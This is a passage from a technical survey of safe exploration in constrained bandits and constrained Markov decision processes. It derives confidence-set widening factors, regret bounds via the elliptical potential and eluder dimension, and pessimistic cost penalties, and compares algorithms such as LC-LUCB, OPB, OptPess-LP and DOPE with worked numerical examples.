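$$r(a_t^*)\;\le\;\text{optimistic reward of }a_t^*\;\le\;\text{optimistic reward of }a_t\;\le\;r(a_t)+\text{width at }a_t.$$

The learner therefore loses at most the width at the action it plays in each round, and its regret is at most the sum of these widths. But the middle inequality holds only if the learner could have chosen $a_t^*$. A cautious learner chooses from $P_t$, which may not contain $a_t^*$.

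This can cause a failure. Suppose a linear problem has a cost limit of 0.3 and a safe action with reward 0.2 and cost 0.1. The learner has played this action and a second one, with reward 0.5, often enough to estimate both accurately. A third action then becomes available, with true reward 0.9 and true cost 0.3. Its features are orthogonal to those of every action the learner has played, so its estimated reward and cost are both 0. Suppose the confidence interval around each estimate has a half-width of 1.

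The pessimistic cost of the third action is 1, so the learner may move only $0.2/0.9\approx0.22$ of the way towards it from the safe action. The optimistic reward of this mixture is about $0.78\times0.2+0.22\times1\approx0.38$, so the learner chooses the second action instead. That action gives no information about the third, so the learner repeats the choice and loses 0.4 in every round. A larger half-width doesn't help, because the learner can then move even less far towards the third action, and the optimistic reward of the mixture stays below 0.4.

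### Widening the reward set

Pacchiano and colleagues solve this by multiplying the radius of the reward set by a factor $\alpha_r$ and leaving the cost set as it is. The larger reward set still contains the true reward function. The cautious set doesn't change, so neither does the safety guarantee. For linear problems whose action sets contain the segments from the safe action, they prove that

$$\alpha_r=1+\frac{2(1-r_0)}{\tau-c_0}$$

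is large enough to make the optimistic reward of $a_t$ at least $r(a_t^*)$ in every round.

The proof compares the learner's choice with a mixture of the best action and the safe one. Let $h$ be the half-width of the cost at $a_t^*$, and let $\Delta=r(a_t^*)-r_0$. Assume that both confidence sets contain the true functions. If $a_t^*$ is in the cautious set, the usual argument applies. Otherwise:

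1. **The mixture is not too close to the safe action.** The estimated cost of $a_t^*$ is at most $\tau+h$, and the pessimistic cost adds another $h$. By the formula for the largest cautious step, the learner can go a fraction $z$ of the way to $a_t^*$, where
$$z\ge\frac{\tau-c_0}{\tau-c_0+2h},\qquad\text{so}\qquad\frac{1-z}{z}\le\frac{2h}{\tau-c_0}.$$
2. **The mixture's true reward** is $r(a_t^*)-(1-z)\Delta$, because rewards are linear.
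3. **Its optimistic reward is higher.** The reward half-width at the mixture is at least $zh$. The cost side has the smaller uncertainty because the learner already knows the safe action's cost. Widening therefore adds at least $(\alpha_r-1)zh$ to the true reward.
4. **The learner's choice looks at least as good as the mixture**, since the mixture was available. Therefore
$$\text{optimistic reward of }a_t\ge r(a_t^*)-(1-z)\Delta+(\alpha_r-1)zh.$$

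The last two terms sum to at least zero if $(\alpha_r-1)h\ge\Delta(1-z)/z$. By the first step, $\alpha_r-1\ge2\Delta/(\tau-c_0)$ is enough. Rewards are at most 1, so $\Delta\le1-r_0$, which gives the formula.

The half-width $h$ cancels, so the same factor works throughout the run. When the cost of the best action is more uncertain, the learner must stop farther from it, but the widened reward set also adds more optimism.

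With $r_0=0.2$, $c_0=0.1$ and $\tau=0.3$, as in the example,

$$\alpha_r=1+\frac{2\times0.8}{0.2}=9.$$

This multiplies the squared radius by 81. The optimistic reward of the mixture rises from 0.38 to about 2.2, so the learner tries it.

Widening the cost set as well would require a larger reward factor and shrink the cautious set. If the learner multiplied the cost radius by $\alpha_c$, the 2 in the formula would become $1+\alpha_c$, so $\alpha_c=2$ would require a reward factor of 13.

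*Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* (Pacchiano et al., 2020) introduced the idea of scaling reward and cost differently. It uses the factor $1+2/(\tau-c_0)$, which is 11 in the example. The later formula improves on this most when the safe action already has a high reward. With $r_0=0.9$ and the same costs, it gives a factor of 2 instead of 11.

The ratio $(1-r_0)/(\tau-c_0)$ thus measures how hard the problem is for this method. A larger ratio makes the bound worse, although one sentence in the later paper says that a smaller ratio makes learning harder. The proof needs only $\Delta$. If the learner in the example knew that no permitted action had a reward above 0.5, it could use a factor of 4 instead of 9.

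The argument also works for randomised policies if we replace the action's feature vector with the policy's average feature vector. For unrelated actions, Pacchiano and colleagues' algorithm OPB estimates each action separately and multiplies the half-width of that action's reward confidence interval by the same factor.

### A bonus for uncertain costs

For nonlinear functions, widening the reward set may not be enough. In the linear case, reward and cost depend on the same features, so an action with an uncertain cost also has an uncertain reward. With two unrelated function classes, the learner may know an action's reward exactly and still be very unsure of its cost. The reward width for that action is then zero, so multiplying it by 9 has no effect.

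Pacchiano and colleagues therefore add the cost width directly. Their learner chooses the cautious policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\text{optimistic reward of }\pi\;+\;\frac{1-r_0}{\tau-c_0}\times\text{cost width at }\pi,$$

where the width at a policy is the largest minus the smallest average cost over the confidence set.

The mixing argument gives this constant too. Let $w$ be the cost width at the best policy. Its pessimistic cost is at most $\tau+w$, so the learner can play it with a probability $z$ satisfying $(1-z)/z\le w/(\tau-c_0)$, and play the safe action otherwise. Every function in the cost set gives the safe action the same cost $c_0$, so the cost width of this mixture is exactly $zw$. The lost reward is at most $(1-z)(1-r_0)$, so a bonus of $(1-r_0)/(\tau-c_0)$ times $zw$ covers it. The linear formula's factor of 2 does not appear here because $w$ is a full width instead of a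 half-width.

With the numbers above, the bonus is 4 times the cost width. The bonus also helps in the earlier four-action example, where a learner kept playing $a_0$, with reward 0.5, and never tried $a_1$, with reward 0.4. In that example, the limit was 0.5 and the safe action's cost was 0.1, so the multiplier is $0.5/0.4=1.25$. Once only $f_1$ and $f_2$ are left, the cost width at $a_1$ is 0.1. The bonus raises the value of $a_1$ to $0.4+1.25\times0.1=0.525$, so the learner now prefers it to $a_0$.

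### Shrinking a permissive target

A learner that picks a permissive target and moves it towards the safe action doesn't need a wider reward set, because the best safe action is always among the possible targets. Sridharan and Yoo take this approach. They say ROFUL, an earlier algorithm by Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh, balances regret and cautious exploration better than methods that explore first.

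Sridharan and Yoo's linear version uses the zero vector as the safe action and requires $\langle f,a\rangle\le b$, so the safety gap is $b$. Let $w$ be the width at the target $\tilde a$. Because $\tilde a$ is permissive, some function in the confidence set gives it a cost of at most $b$, and every other function gives it at most $b+w$. Costs are linear, so multiplying $\tilde a$ by $b/(b+w)$ brings them all down to at most $b$. The largest cautious multiplier $\gamma$ is therefore at least $b/(b+w)$.

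Suppose that moving from the target to zero raises the loss by at most $D$, and that losses change in proportion to distance at worst. Playing $\gamma\tilde a$ then adds at most $(1-\gamma)D$, while the width at the action actually played is $\gamma w$. The ratio is

$$\frac{(1-\gamma)D}{\gamma w}=\frac Dw\Big(\frac1\gamma-1\Big)\le\frac Db.$$

This is the factor $\kappa$, the most reward the learner gives up per unit of width. With $b=0.2$ and $D=0.8$, it is 4, which is also the multiplier on the cost-width bonus. If the width at the target is 0.3, the learner can go at least 40% of the way to it. In the worst case, the learner loses $0.6\times0.8=0.48$, which is 4 times the width of 0.12 at the action it plays.

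The paper's formula for $\kappa$ should take the worst case over targets in the permissive set. It uses the cautious set instead, but targets in that set need no shrinking. The proof of the bound on $\gamma$ does cover the permissive set.

For other classes, the learner needs another way to turn targets into cautious actions:

- With a finite list of actions, Sridharan and Yoo assume that any two functions differ by at least $\Delta_0$ at some initially safe action. The learner plays the action with the largest width until only one function remains. It loses at most 1 per round, and the width is at least $\Delta_0$, so $\kappa\le1/\Delta_0$. Their definition picks the widest of all actions, but to stay safe the learner must pick the widest cautious one.
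- If the constraint is an increasing function of $\langle f,a\rangle-b$, shrinking still works. With slopes between $\underline c$ and $\overline c$, the bound on $\kappa$ grows by a factor of $\overline c/\underline c^2$.
- In general, the learner can solve an optimisation problem for the best cautious distribution, but the problem requires a value of $\kappa$, and the best value is known only in hindsight. Sridharan and Yoo suggest trying powers of 2 up to $\sqrt T$ and choosing among them with a standard bandit algorithm. This adds regret of order $\sqrt{T\log T}$ and doesn't affect safety, because every candidate plays only cautious actions.

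### Summing the widths in linear models

Each of these methods reduces regret to a sum of widths. For LC-LUCB, Pacchiano and colleagues' linear algorithm with the widened reward set, the loss in round $t$ is at most

$$(\alpha_r+1)\sqrt{\beta_t}\,\sqrt{u_t},\qquad u_t=x_t^\top V_{t-1}^{-1}x_t,$$

where $V_{t-1}$ is the matrix of data available before the round. The optimistic parameter can be $\alpha_r\sqrt{\beta_t}$ away from the estimate, and the true one another $\sqrt{\beta_t}$. The paper's bound for LC-LUCB leaves out the $+1$, but its bound for randomised policies includes it.

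The remaining task is to bound the sum of $\sqrt{u_t}$, whatever actions the learner plays. The tool is called the elliptical potential. Playing $x_t$ multiplies the determinant of $V$ by $1+u_t$, so

$$\sum_{t=1}^T\log(1+u_t)=\log\frac{\det V_T}{\lambda^d}\le d\log\Big(1+\frac{TL^2}{d\lambda}\Big).$$

If $\lambda\ge L^2$, every $u_t$ is at most 1, and then $u_t\le2\log(1+u_t)$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

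$$\sum_{t=1}^T\sqrt{u_t}\le\sqrt{T\sum_{t=1}^Tu_t}\le\sqrt{2Td\log\Big(1+\frac{TL^2}{d\lambda}\Big)}.$$

Pacchiano and colleagues require only $\lambda\ge1$, which is enough if no feature vector is longer than 1.

Uncertain actions increase the determinant the most, so the learner cannot keep finding them. With $d=5$, $T=10{,}000$ and $\lambda=L=1$, the bound is about 872. If the learner plays five orthogonal directions 2,000 times each, the sum is about 440, roughly half the bound.

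Multiplying by the radius gives

$$\text{Regret}(T)\le(\alpha_r+1)\sqrt{\beta_T}\,\sqrt{2Td\log\Big(1+\frac{TL^2}{d\lambda}\Big)}.$$

The radius itself grows like $\sqrt{d\log T}$, so the total is of order $\alpha_rd\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors.

The constants in the bound are large. In the five-dimensional example from the section on linear models, $\sqrt{\beta_T}$ is about 4.9 after 10,000 rounds. The right-hand side would be about 8,600 with $\alpha_r=1$, but it is about 43,000 with $\alpha_r=9$, which is useless because regret over those rounds can never exceed 10,000. With $\alpha_r=9$, the bound drops below $T$ only after about 330,000 rounds. After a million rounds it is about 617,000, or 0.62 per round.

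When a learner samples its action from a policy, the regret bound must also cover the difference between the drawn action and the policy's average. Pacchiano and colleagues' bound on this difference adds about 273,000 to the regret bound in the million-round example.

### Counting surprises in general classes

A general class has no matrix whose determinant we can track, so we use the eluder dimension instead. Both Pacchiano and colleagues and Sridharan and Yoo use the following definition, up to small details.

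An action $a$ is $\varepsilon$-dependent on a list of earlier actions if any two functions in $F$ that are close on the list are also close at $a$. More precisely, if

$$\sqrt{\sum_i\big(f(a_i)-f'(a_i)\big)^2}\le\varepsilon,\qquad\text{then}\qquad|f(a)-f'(a)|\le\varepsilon.$$

Otherwise it is $\varepsilon$-independent, which means that the earlier actions do not determine its value to within $\varepsilon$. The eluder dimension $d_E$ at scale $\varepsilon$ is the length of the longest sequence in which, for some $\varepsilon'\ge\varepsilon$, every action is $\varepsilon'$-independent of the ones before it.

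In the original four-action example, the eluder dimension at scale 0.25 is 2. One longest sequence is $a_1, a_2$. The functions $f_1$ and $f_3$ differ by 0.3 at $a_1$, while $f_1$ and $f_2$ differ by only 0.1 at $a_1$ but by 0.3 at $a_2$. Any two functions that are close on both actions are close everywhere, so no third action can be added. For any finite class, the eluder dimension is at most $|F|-1$. For linear functions, it is of order $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

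**How often the width can exceed $\varepsilon$.** Suppose the width at $a_t$ is more than $\varepsilon$. Then two functions $f$ and $f'$ in the confidence set differ by more than $\varepsilon$ at $a_t$. If $a_t$ is $\varepsilon$-dependent on a list of earlier actions, the squared distance between $f$ and $f'$ on that list must be more than $\varepsilon^2$. If it is dependent on $N$ lists with no rounds in common, the total is more than $N\varepsilon^2$. But both functions are within the squared radius $\beta$ of the centre. Writing $\hat y_s$ for the centre's value in round $s$, and using $(x+y)^2\le2x^2+2y^2$,

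$$N\varepsilon^2<\sum_{s<t}\big(f(a_s)-f'(a_s)\big)^2\le2\sum_{s<t}\big(f(a_s)-\hat y_s\big)^2+2\sum_{s<t}\big(f'(a_s)-\hat y_s\big)^2\le4\beta.$$

So $N$ is less than $4\beta/\varepsilon^2$.

Now sort the rounds with width above $\varepsilon$ into $N$ lists, adding each action to a list on which it is still independent. Each list can hold at most $d_E$ actions. If there are more than $Nd_E$ such rounds, some action must therefore be dependent on all $N$ lists. Combining the two facts,

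$$\text{number of rounds with width above }\varepsilon\;\le\;\Big(\frac{4\beta}{\varepsilon^2}+1\Big)d_E.$$

Sridharan and Yoo state this lemma with the constant 4 but write 20 in the proof. The steps above show that 4 is correct. It also agrees with the simplest case, a single action, where the width after $n$ plays is at most $2\sqrt{\beta/n}$ and so exceeds $\varepsilon$ for at most $4\beta/\varepsilon^2$ plays. With $\beta=19.8$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the bound is about 7,900 rounds per unit of eluder dimension, compared with about 39,600 if the constant were 20.

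**From counts to a sum.** Sridharan and Yoo choose a small threshold $s$. Rounds with width at most $s$ add at most $sT$. They divide the other rounds into bands, with widths from $s$ to $2s$, from $2s$ to $4s$, and so on. The band that starts at $2^is$ contributes at most

$$2^{i+1}s\times\frac{5\beta}{(2^is)^2}\,d_E=\frac{10\,\beta d_E}{2^is}.$$

The 5 is the 4 from the count plus 1 to cover the extra term. Adding up all the bands doubles the first one, which gives

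$$\sum_{t=1}^T\text{width at }a_t\le sT+\frac{20\,\beta d_E}{s}.$$

This 20 is correct and is unrelated to the misprint. Setting $s=\sqrt{20\beta d_E/T}$, where $d_E$ is the eluder dimension at the chosen scale $s$, makes the two terms equal, and their sum is about $8.9\sqrt{\beta d_ET}$.

Ranking the widths from largest to smallest gives a better constant. By the count above, the $k$-th largest is at most $2\sqrt{\beta d_E/(k-d_E)}$ for $k>d_E$. Summing over $k$, and using the fact that widths are at most 1, gives

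$$\sum_{t=1}^T\text{width at }a_t\le d_E+1+4\sqrt{\beta d_ET},$$

where $d_E$ is now measured at scale $1/T$, and the 1 covers all smaller widths. For a randomised policy, the average width can differ from the width at the drawn action. With high probability, this adds a term of order $\sqrt T$.

The regret bound is proportional to the square root of $\beta$, but the number of rounds before the bound is useful is proportional to $\beta$ itself. Suppose the reward and cost classes each have 1,000 functions and eluder dimension 10, and the cost-width bonus has a multiplier of 4. The regret over $T$ rounds is then at most about $5\times4\sqrt{10\beta T}$. With the direct radius for finite classes, $\beta$ is about 21, and the bound drops below $T$ after about 85,000 rounds. With the published constant of 512, that takes about 33 million rounds.

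### Upper and lower bounds

The table compares the results, leaving out constants and logarithms. In it, $\rho = (1-r_0)/(\tau-c_0)$, $d_r$ and $d_c$ are the eluder dimensions of the reward and cost classes, and $\beta_r$ and $\beta_c$ are their squared radii.

| Problem | Upper bound on regret | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, $d$ features | $(1+\rho)\,d\sqrt T$ | Larger of $d\sqrt T$ and $\frac{1-r_0}{(\tau-c_0)^2}$ |
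| $K$ unrelated actions, average cost limited | $(1+\rho)\sqrt{KT}$ | Larger of $\sqrt{KT}$ and $\frac{1-r_0}{(\tau-c_0)^2}$ |
| General classes, average cost limited | $\sqrt{d_r\beta_rT}+\rho\sqrt{d_c\beta_cT}+d_r+\rho d_c$ | Not given |

All of these results come from Pacchiano and colleagues. For linear problems, earlier explore-first methods had regret of order $T^{2/3}$. The sampling method Safe-LTS has a regret bound of order $d^{3/2}\sqrt T/\tau$ when the safe action has zero cost. LC-LUCB's bound is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt d$.

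Sridharan and Yoo's bound applies to a learner that sees the full loss function after each round. With probability at least $1-3\delta$, its regret is at most

$$\kappa\,\min_s\Big\{sT+\frac{20\,\beta d_E}{s}\Big\}+\text{regret of the target-choosing algorithm}+\sqrt{2T\log(1/\delta)}.$$

For linear losses and constraints, the total is of order $(d/b)\sqrt T\log(T/(d\delta))$. The expression in braces also bounds the total violations of a learner that plays its permissive targets without shrinking them, and that learner's only regret is that of the target-choosing algorithm. Avoiding violations altogether therefore adds $\kappa$ times the sum of widths to the regret.

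In the lower bounds for linear and unrelated actions, the term with the inverse square of the safety gap doesn't grow with $T$, and it matters most when the gap is small compared with the length of the run. Pacchiano and colleagues consider a gap of $1/(\sqrt d\,T^{3/8})$. Regret must then be at least of order $dT^{3/4}$, whereas an unconstrained learner can achieve $d\sqrt T$. Their upper bound in this case is of order $d^{3/2}T^{7/8}$, which is larger than the lower bound by a factor of $\sqrt d\,T^{1/8}$.

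If we ignore $d$, $r_0$, constants and logarithms, the upper bound for a fixed gap $g$ is $\sqrt T/g$, and the lower bound is the larger of $\sqrt T$ and $1/g^2$. The bounds agree when $T$ is about $1/g^2$, where regret is still proportional to $T$. For larger $T$, the ratio of the upper bound to the lower bound grows until $T$ reaches $1/g^4$, then stays at $1/g$.

So we don't know whether a small safety gap increases regret in every later round or only adds a fixed amount to the total. The lower bound would allow an algorithm with regret of order $d\sqrt T+1/g^2$, which in long runs would do almost as well as an unconstrained learner. None of the algorithms here has such a guarantee. Sridharan and Yoo's own lower bound doesn't settle the question, because it shows only when regret must grow linearly in $T$.

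The constants widen the gap between the lower and upper bounds even further. In the five-dimensional example with a million rounds, the lower bound is about 85, and the upper bound for LC-LUCB is about 617,000.

### The simulations

Pacchiano and colleagues compare LC-LUCB with Safe-LTS in two sets of simulations, averaging each over 10 runs.

In the first, the safe action is the zero vector. The other actions are ten cyclic shifts of the vector $(0,1,\dots,9)$, scaled to length 1, and the segments joining them to zero. The true reward vector is the unshifted vector, and the true cost vector is its reverse. The limits are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and other versions use three and five dimensions. LC-LUCB had lower regret than Safe-LTS in every setting and satisfied the constraint. The problem became harder as the limit approached zero.

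The safe action has zero cost, so the safety gap equals the limit, and the theory's factor $\alpha_r$ falls from 11 at a limit of 0.2 to 5 at 0.5 and 3.5 at 0.8. But changing the limit also changes which actions are allowed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gap. In ten dimensions, the action with the highest reward has a cost of $120/285\approx0.42$. Limits of 0.5 and 0.8 permit it, while a limit of 0.2 permits going less than half of the way from the safe action to it.

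In the second set of experiments, the actions form a ball of radius 1 in five or ten dimensions. Each run draws new reward and cost vectors at random, and a new limit between 0 and 1. To make LC-LUCB's optimisation feasible, Pacchiano and colleagues replace the ball with segments from zero to randomly chosen points. The text gives the number of points as both 100 and 1,000. LC-LUCB again had lower regret.

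The paper also tests OPB, the algorithm for unrelated actions, with 5, 10 or 20 actions and the same three limits, using 10 random problems per setting. The safe action has reward 0 and cost 0, and the other actions' mean rewards and costs are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Regret was higher for smaller limits. The paper says it grows inversely with the safety gap, but three limits and 10 problems per setting are too few to distinguish that from other rates.

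The last simulation has four actions with mean rewards 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 and mean costs 0, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.2. The fourth action is the best permitted one at every limit tested, from 0.8 down to 0.2, so the benchmark stays the same, unlike in the ten-dimensional problem. OPB satisfied the constraint and approached the best reward, but its regret was higher at smaller limits.

Even here, changing the limit changes more than the gap. At a limit of 0.2, the best action's cost is exactly at the limit, so its pessimistic cost stays above the limit and OPB has to keep mixing in the safe action. If the pessimistic cost is 0.25, OPB can play the best action at most 80% of the time, and playing the safe action otherwise adds 0.12 regret per round. At a limit of 0.8, the same uncertainty adds no regret.

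Lowering the limit also changes the algorithm's settings. The factor used to widen reward estimates, as set by the theory, rises from 3.25 at a limit of 0.8 to 10 at a limit of 0.2, so OPB explores more when the gap is small, whether or not the problem requires it. Some of the extra regret may therefore come from this widening rather than from the difficulty of learning safely.

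## Confidence sets in constrained Markov decision processes

Unlike actions in a bandit, many real decisions affect later rounds. A drug that does little harm today, for example, may leave a patient in a condition that makes every later treatment riskier. To keep the total harm over the course of treatment within a limit, the learner has to estimate how likely each action is to lead to each condition, as well as how much harm the action does. It therefore needs confidence sets for both.

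### Episodes, policies and expected costs

A Markov decision process models such problems with $S$ states and $A$ actions. The learner plays $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each. At step $h$ it sees the current state $s$, chooses an action $a$, and observes a noisy reward and a noisy cost, whose means lie between 0 and 1. The next state is $s'$ with probability $P_h(s'\mid s,a)$. The learner doesn't know these transition probabilities, the mean rewards or the mean costs.

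A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state at each step. Its expected cost over an episode is

$$V^\pi(c,P)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H}c_h(s_h,a_h)\Big],$$

and its expected reward $V^\pi(r,P)$ is the same sum with rewards. In a constrained Markov decision process, the learner must choose policies with $V^\pi(c,P)\le\tau$. Regret adds up, over the episodes, how far the expected reward of each chosen policy falls short of the best safe policy's. A known safe policy with expected cost $c_0$ takes the place of the safe action, and the safety gap is again $\tau-c_0$.

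The limit applies to the average, so individual episodes can exceed it.

Let $q_h(s,a)$ be the probability that a policy reaches state $s$ at step $h$ and takes action $a$ there. The expected cost is the sum of $q_h(s,a)\,c_h(s,a)$, which is linear in these probabilities. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) explains that a learner who knew all the costs, rewards and transitions could therefore find the best safe policy by linear programming. The usual method of working backwards from the last step can fail, because the limit on expected cost applies jointly to decisions in states that no single episode visits together. The best policy may also have to choose actions at random.

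As in bandits with a limit on average cost, the learner can also mix the safe policy with a riskier one, here by choosing between them at random at the start of each episode.

### Intervals from counts

With finitely many states and actions, the learner can estimate everything by counting. Suppose it has taken action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$ a total of $n$ times. It estimates the mean cost by the average observed cost, and each transition probability by the fraction of times that next state followed. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, put an interval around each estimate with the same half-width:

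$$b=\sqrt{\frac{Z}{n}},\qquad Z=\log\frac{16\,S^2AHK}{\delta}.$$

For a single mean cost, the squared difference from the average, summed over $n$ visits, is at most $nb^2=Z$. So $Z$ is the squared radius of a confidence set for one number, and the full confidence set combines many such sets.

The factors inside the logarithm count the intervals. Each of the $SAH$ combinations of state, action and step has $S$ possible next states, so there are $S^2AH$ transition probabilities. The factor $K$ appears because the number of visits to a combination depends on earlier results. Liu and colleagues imagine drawing $K$ outcomes in advance for every combination, so that the $n$th visit reveals the $n$th outcome. They then apply a bound for a fixed sample size to each $n$ from 1 to $K$ and take a union bound. The constant 16 accounts for the reward and cost intervals and for some events in the regret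 proof.

With three states, two actions, six steps, $K=10^6$ episodes and $\delta=0.05$, $Z$ is about 24.3. The factor $K$ accounts for 13.8 of this, which a mixture or stitched bound would reduce.

*Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses $\log(SAHK/\delta)$ instead, with only one factor of $S$. Its interval contains twice this logarithm, which is enough to make up for the missing factor of $S$.

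### How transition error becomes a cost

Even a learner that knows every cost exactly can underestimate the cost of a policy, because it may underestimate the chance of reaching an expensive state. Let $\hat P$ be the estimated transition function, and let $V_{h+1}^\pi(s')$ be the true expected cost from state $s'$ at step $h+1$ to the end of the episode. Then

$$V^\pi(c,P)-V^\pi(c,\hat P)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\hat P}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{s'}\big(P_h-\hat P_h\big)(s'\mid s_h,a_h)\,V_{h+1}^\pi(s')\Big].$$

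The proof replaces the estimated transitions with the true ones, one step at a time. Each replacement changes the total by the change in each next state's probability times the cost still to come from that state, summed over the next states.

The cost still to come is at most $H$, and each of the $S$ probabilities is wrong by at most $b$. The error from one step is therefore at most $HSb$. Liu and colleagues add this to the estimated cost, along with $b$ for the error in the cost itself:

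$$\text{pessimistic cost}=\hat c_h(s,a)+(1+HS)\,b.$$

If every interval contains its true value, the total pessimistic cost of any policy under $\hat P$ is at least its true expected cost. The learner can then treat $\hat P$ as correct and search for the best policy whose pessimistic cost is within the limit. This search is still a linear program.

Suppose each episode has two steps, and there are two actions and three states (start, good and bad). The learner knows that the only cost is 1, for being in the bad state at step two. With 10,000 episodes and $\delta=0.05$, $Z$ is 18.6. The policy being considered takes an action at step one that has led to the bad state in 250 of 2,500 tries.

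The estimated cost of the policy is 0.10, and the half-width $b$ is 0.086. The policy therefore costs at most about 0.19 under any transition function in the confidence set. But the transition penalty for the first step alone is $2\times3\times0.086\approx0.52$, which raises the pessimistic cost to 0.62. The limit is 0.25, so the penalty rules out the policy even though it is safe under every transition function in the set.

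Two changes reduce the penalty without weakening the guarantee:

- After step $h$, only $H-h$ steps remain, so the cost still to come is at most $H-h$. Here that is 1 instead of 2.
- The true and estimated probabilities both sum to 1, so the errors sum to zero. Subtracting the same constant from every future cost therefore changes nothing. If the future costs lie between 0 and 1, we can shift them to lie between $-1/2$ and $1/2$, which halves the bound.

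The penalty is now 0.13, and the policy passes with a pessimistic cost of 0.23. Since the half-width shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, a penalty that is a quarter as large at the same $n$ reaches a given size with a sixteenth of the data.

The learner could also compute the exact worst case for one policy by working backwards from the last step. Using this exact value to search over all policies is harder, because the problem is no longer a linear program.

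### Being optimistic about everything

OptCMDP, an algorithm by Efroni and colleagues, uses a permissive set. It builds confidence intervals for the objective, the constraint costs and the transitions, then picks the policy and transition function that look best when all of these take their most favourable values. Like the bandit methods that choose from a permissive set, it assumes that a safe policy exists but doesn't need to know one in advance.

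The drawback is that the learner can break the limit. Efroni and colleagues prove that regret and total violation both grow like $\sqrt K$. Their violation total counts only the episodes over the limit, so safe episodes cannot cancel unsafe ones. They also study faster algorithms that penalize cost with a weight adjusted after each episode. For these, they bound only the signed total, which allows such cancellation.

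Later papers differ on how Efroni and colleagues' bound depends on the number of states, $S$. The original bound includes the number of possible transitions. Liu and colleagues convert it to $H^2\sqrt{S^3AK}$, while Yu and colleagues give $H^2\sqrt{S^2AK}$.

### Zero violations and bounded violations

OptPess-LP, the first of Liu and colleagues' two algorithms, uses the pessimistic cost above. At first, even the safe policy's pessimistic cost is over the limit, so the algorithm plays that policy until its pessimistic cost falls below $(\tau+c_0)/2$. For gaps below 1, this takes at most about $H^4S^3A/(\tau-c_0)^2$ episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. The algorithm then picks the policy with the highest optimistic reward in the cautious set. As in bandits, the reward bonus has to be larger than the cost penalty. With three states, six steps and a safety gap of 2.4, the reward bonus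 is $209b$ and the cost penalty is $19b$.

The second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, is for a learner that knows some policy has cost $c_0$ but doesn't know which. It estimates costs optimistically and, to limit violations, tightens the cost limit in episode $k$ by an amount that shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt k$. The idea comes from the earlier bandit algorithm with a tightened cost limit. The running total of violations stays below a constant independent of $K$, although safe episodes can again offset unsafe ones in this total.

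That constant can be very large. With three states, two actions, six steps, a limit of 3, a safety gap of 2.4 and $\delta=0.05$, the tightening takes about 36 million episodes to fall to half the safety gap. The leading term of the bound allows the largest possible violation, 3, in each of these episodes.

### Smaller penalties

Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021), in *DOPE*, use narrower intervals for transitions that are nearly certain. If $\hat p$ is the estimated probability of a next state, the half-width is

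$$\sqrt{\frac{4\,\hat p(1-\hat p)L}{n}}+\frac{14L}{3n},\qquad L=\log\frac{2SAHK}{\delta}.$$

The penalty is $H$ times the sum of these half-widths over next states. Since the estimated probabilities sum to 1, the sum of the square-root terms grows at most like $\sqrt S$, whereas Liu and colleagues' penalty grows like $S$. The smaller penalty improves the regret bound by a factor of $\sqrt S$.

DOPE also chooses the most favourable transition function in the confidence set instead of using $\hat P$. The chosen function and the true one can be up to two half-widths apart, since they may lie on opposite sides of $\hat P$. The penalty is still large enough because centring the future costs halves the bound on the resulting error.

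The following comparison uses the settings of Bura and colleagues' first experiment, which has three states, two actions, six steps, a cost limit of 3 and a safe policy with cost 0.6. The safety gap is therefore 2.4, which allows a penalty of 0.4 per step. The table shows how many visits a state-action pair needs at a given step before its penalty falls to 0.4, assuming a million episodes and an overall failure probability of 5%.

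| Penalty | Visits needed |
|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | 55,000 |
| DOPE, next state always the same | 6,100 |
| DOPE, all next states equally likely | 57,000 |
| DOPE with Yu and colleagues' correction | 270,000 |

With so few states, DOPE has an advantage only when transitions are predictable. Transitions are predictable in this experiment, where each action either moves the learner to the next state or keeps it in place.

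The last row concerns a flaw that Yu and colleagues found. The proof that the safe policy remains available relies on the penalty never increasing. But if an action has always led to the same state and then leads to a different one, the estimated variance rises, and the penalty can rise with it. They suggest replacing the variance with an upper bound that depends only on the visit count, but this removes the benefit of predictable transitions.

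A correction with a smaller drawback is to keep only the transition functions that have been in every confidence set so far, as a bandit learner can do with cost functions. The learner can then use the smallest penalty it has calculated for each state, action and step, so the penalty never increases and DOPE's advantage remains.

Yu and colleagues' algorithm, DOPE+, reduces the dependence on the episode length $H$. The effect of a transition error depends on how much the future cost varies between possible next states. DOPE allows for a future cost of up to $H$ at every step, which gives a total of order $H^2$. But the future cost can't vary that much at every step, because the total cost of an episode lies between 0 and $H$ and so has variance of at most about $H^2$. Yu and colleagues prove that the expected sum of the one-step variances is at most $2H^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,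 the corresponding standard deviations then add up to at most $\sqrt2\,H^{1.5}$, which is 232 instead of 900 for a 30-step episode.

The constants in the DOPE+ penalty are too large for practical use. One term is $10^4H^2S^2\big(\log(SAHK/\delta)\big)^2$ divided by the number of visits. In the three-state example, this term still exceeds 1,700 per step after a million visits, although no policy can have a total cost above 6.

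| Algorithm | Confidence sets | Safe policy | Leading term of regret | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP | Optimistic costs and transitions | Must exist | $H^2S\sqrt{AK}$ | Same order as regret |
| OptPess-LP | Pessimistic costs, equal half-widths | Known, with its cost | $\frac{H^3}{\tau-c_0}\sqrt{S^3AK}$ | None |
| OptPess-PrimalDual | Optimistic costs, tightened limit | Only its cost is known | $\frac{H^3}{\tau-c_0}\sqrt{S^3AK}$ | Signed total bounded |
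| DOPE | Pessimistic costs, variance-based transitions | Known, with its cost | $\frac{H^3}{\tau-c_0}S\sqrt{AK}$ | None |
| DOPE+ | As DOPE, smaller dependence on $H$ | Known, with its cost | $\frac{H^{2.5}}{\tau-c_0}S\sqrt{AK}$ | None |

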